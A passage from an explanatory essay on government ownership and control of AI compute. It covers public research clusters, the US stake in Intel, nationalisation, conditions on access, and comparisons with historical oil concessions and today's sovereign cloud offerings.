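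In the **United States**, the National Science Foundation has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. Researchers submit proposals to use it, and private companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft supply much of the compute. The Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. One of them, El Capitan, mainly simulates nuclear weapons, while outside scientists compete for time on others. In October 2025, the department announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

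Reliable national totals are rare, so the programmes are easier to compare with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If each of their Nvidia chips counts as one H100, JUPITER has 1.4% of that and Isambard-AI has 0.3%. Solstice would have around 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is 14% of OpenAI's compute and about 2% of AI compute in the United States. Outside China, these programmes matter mostly to academics and small companies, who are also the least able to rent large clusters elsewhere.

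### Shares in companies and proposals to nationalise

Governments can also buy part of a company. In August 2025, the United States took 9.9% of Intel, the chip maker, for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% cheaply, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip factories falls below 51%. This makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders.

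The shares probably added little to the government's influence over Intel. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and the company was still waiting for the grants. Intel makes chips and doesn't rent out much AI compute, so the stake also gives the government little say over who uses that compute.

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure themselves. He had been denying that the company wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said governments could buy a lot of computing power and decide how to use it, and that any profit should go to them. The proposal would also suit OpenAI, which needs huge amounts of compute and would rather not borrow the money for it.

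Nationalising existing data centres would go much further. The government would acquire the owner's residual rights, so it could refuse a tenant when the contract ended without needing a law to justify the refusal. But an American president probably couldn't do this alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners.

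### Whether public owners have steered their users

The clearest conditions on conduct come from Europe. In 2024, the European Commission and EuroHPC gave four start-ups a total of 8 million chip-hours and expected them in return to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, an equal share would be worth $6 million. A start-up might prefer to keep its model private, but the companies knew about the condition when they entered the competition, so it may have attracted those already willing to publish.

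Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites in the early stages of construction would have to remove foreign ones. The order affects which chips data centres buy, and tenants then have to adapt their software to Chinese chips, but it doesn't restrict what tenants build.

There is little evidence that a public owner has threatened to take compute away from a particular user over its behaviour. Public programmes mostly influence research by choosing which projects to support. If Britain's programme directors set aside a million chip-hours for work on new medicines, some researchers will probably move into medicine, even though nobody threatened them. Davies and Vipra want governments to use access to influence users more deliberately. They recommend exploring conditions that would keep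 a few companies from capturing most of the benefit, and asking users for environmental commitments.

A government might use its compute the way the United States has used research money. In 2025, the NSF, which leads the American compute pilot, cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. That year the Trump administration also cut off research money to universities and demanded changes in how they were run. Columbia, which had lost $400 million in grants and contracts, agreed to pay about $220 million and accept outside monitoring. Harvard, which has a much larger endowment, refused the administration's demands and lost access to $2.2 billion. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the Harvard freeze was unlawful.

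In both cases the government supplied something the universities couldn't easily replace, and it made demands about hiring and admissions that had little to do with the research. Losing government compute would hurt most universities far less today. If more of their research came to depend on public machines, the government could threaten to cut off access in the same way, and a researcher whose experiment stopped halfway might not be able to wait for a court ruling.

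### What oil concessions show about title

States have owned valuable resources without controlling them. In the first half of the twentieth century, American and European companies produced most of the Middle East's oil under concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas in exchange for payments to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these concessions with the "sovereign" AI services that Nvidia and the big cloud companies now sell.

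In Iran, the dispute was often about formulas. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, calculated what it owed the state, and Yew and colleagues describe how the technical detail narrowed what Iranians could negotiate over. The original 1901 concession entitled Iran to 16% of annual profits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company made £10 million in profit but shifted £4 million of it to its own shipping business by selling that business oil cheaply. Iran would receive 16% of £6 million, or £960,000, instead of £1.6 million. Iran could object only if it could read the accounts and knew what the oil was worth.

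Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. The British staff left, their company organised a boycott, and output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to a small fraction of that by 1952. After a coup backed by Britain and the United States in 1953, a group of foreign companies returned to run the fields and took half the profit, while Iran kept formal ownership. The case is an imperfect test of how much the loss of skilled staff mattered, because the boycott would have kept Iran from selling much oil even if its engineers had run the fields perfectly.

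New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control. But Yew and colleagues quote a judgement that without the ability to scrutinise operations, countries could exercise little "more than token authority over the oil companies". Saudi Arabia avoided this by buying Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in stages between 1973 and 1980, while keeping many of the American staff and training Saudis to replace them.

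Skilled workers aren't always hard to replace. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, most of the foreign pilots who guided the ships walked out, and many Europeans expected traffic to stop. Egypt hired and trained replacements, and the ships kept moving until the invasion later that year.

A country that buys a sovereign cloud could be closer to Iran or to Egypt, depending on what its own staff can do. The country may own the building, the chips and the data while a foreign company writes the software, installs the updates and repairs the faults. Yew and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, as an example. Microsoft had argued that a school, as the legal controller of its pupils' data, was responsible for answering requests about it. According to the complaint, the school couldn't see enough of Microsoft's systems to answer them.

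The comparison with oil has limits. Foreign oil companies wanted a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies are selling countries something they lack. A government that can't run an oilfield can leave the oil in the ground until it learns how, but chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that can't run its data centre will probably own outdated machines by the time it can. This gives the foreign operator a stronger hold than the oil companies had.

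The cloud companies have tried to address the worry about skill. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, staffed by EU residents. It says this cloud can keep running if cut off from the rest of the company, and that those staff can use a copy of the source code in an emergency. Microsoft has promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if necessary. The code would help a local team through the first weeks, but the team would then have to find and fix security flaws without the thousands of engineers who wrote the software.

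A single country may not be able to afford this kind of skill. France started its first sovereign cloud in 2009 and closed it as a failure in 2020 because few customers used it. Lehdonvirta suggests that cloud computing may require a scale that a medium-sized state can't sustain. Amazon can spread the cost of security and research over millions of customers, and in 2023 Google was spending about twice as much on research and development as the whole British public sector. He sees two options for Britain: sharing a publicly owned cloud with countries such as France and Germany, or continuing to rely on American companies and managing the dependence through politics.

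Joint ownership would again raise Ostrom's questions about who sets the rules and what happens to a member that breaks them. A government that relies on a foreign operator can at least find out how dependent it is by cutting the link to the supplier for a month and having local staff run the service alone while ministries and hospitals keep using it.
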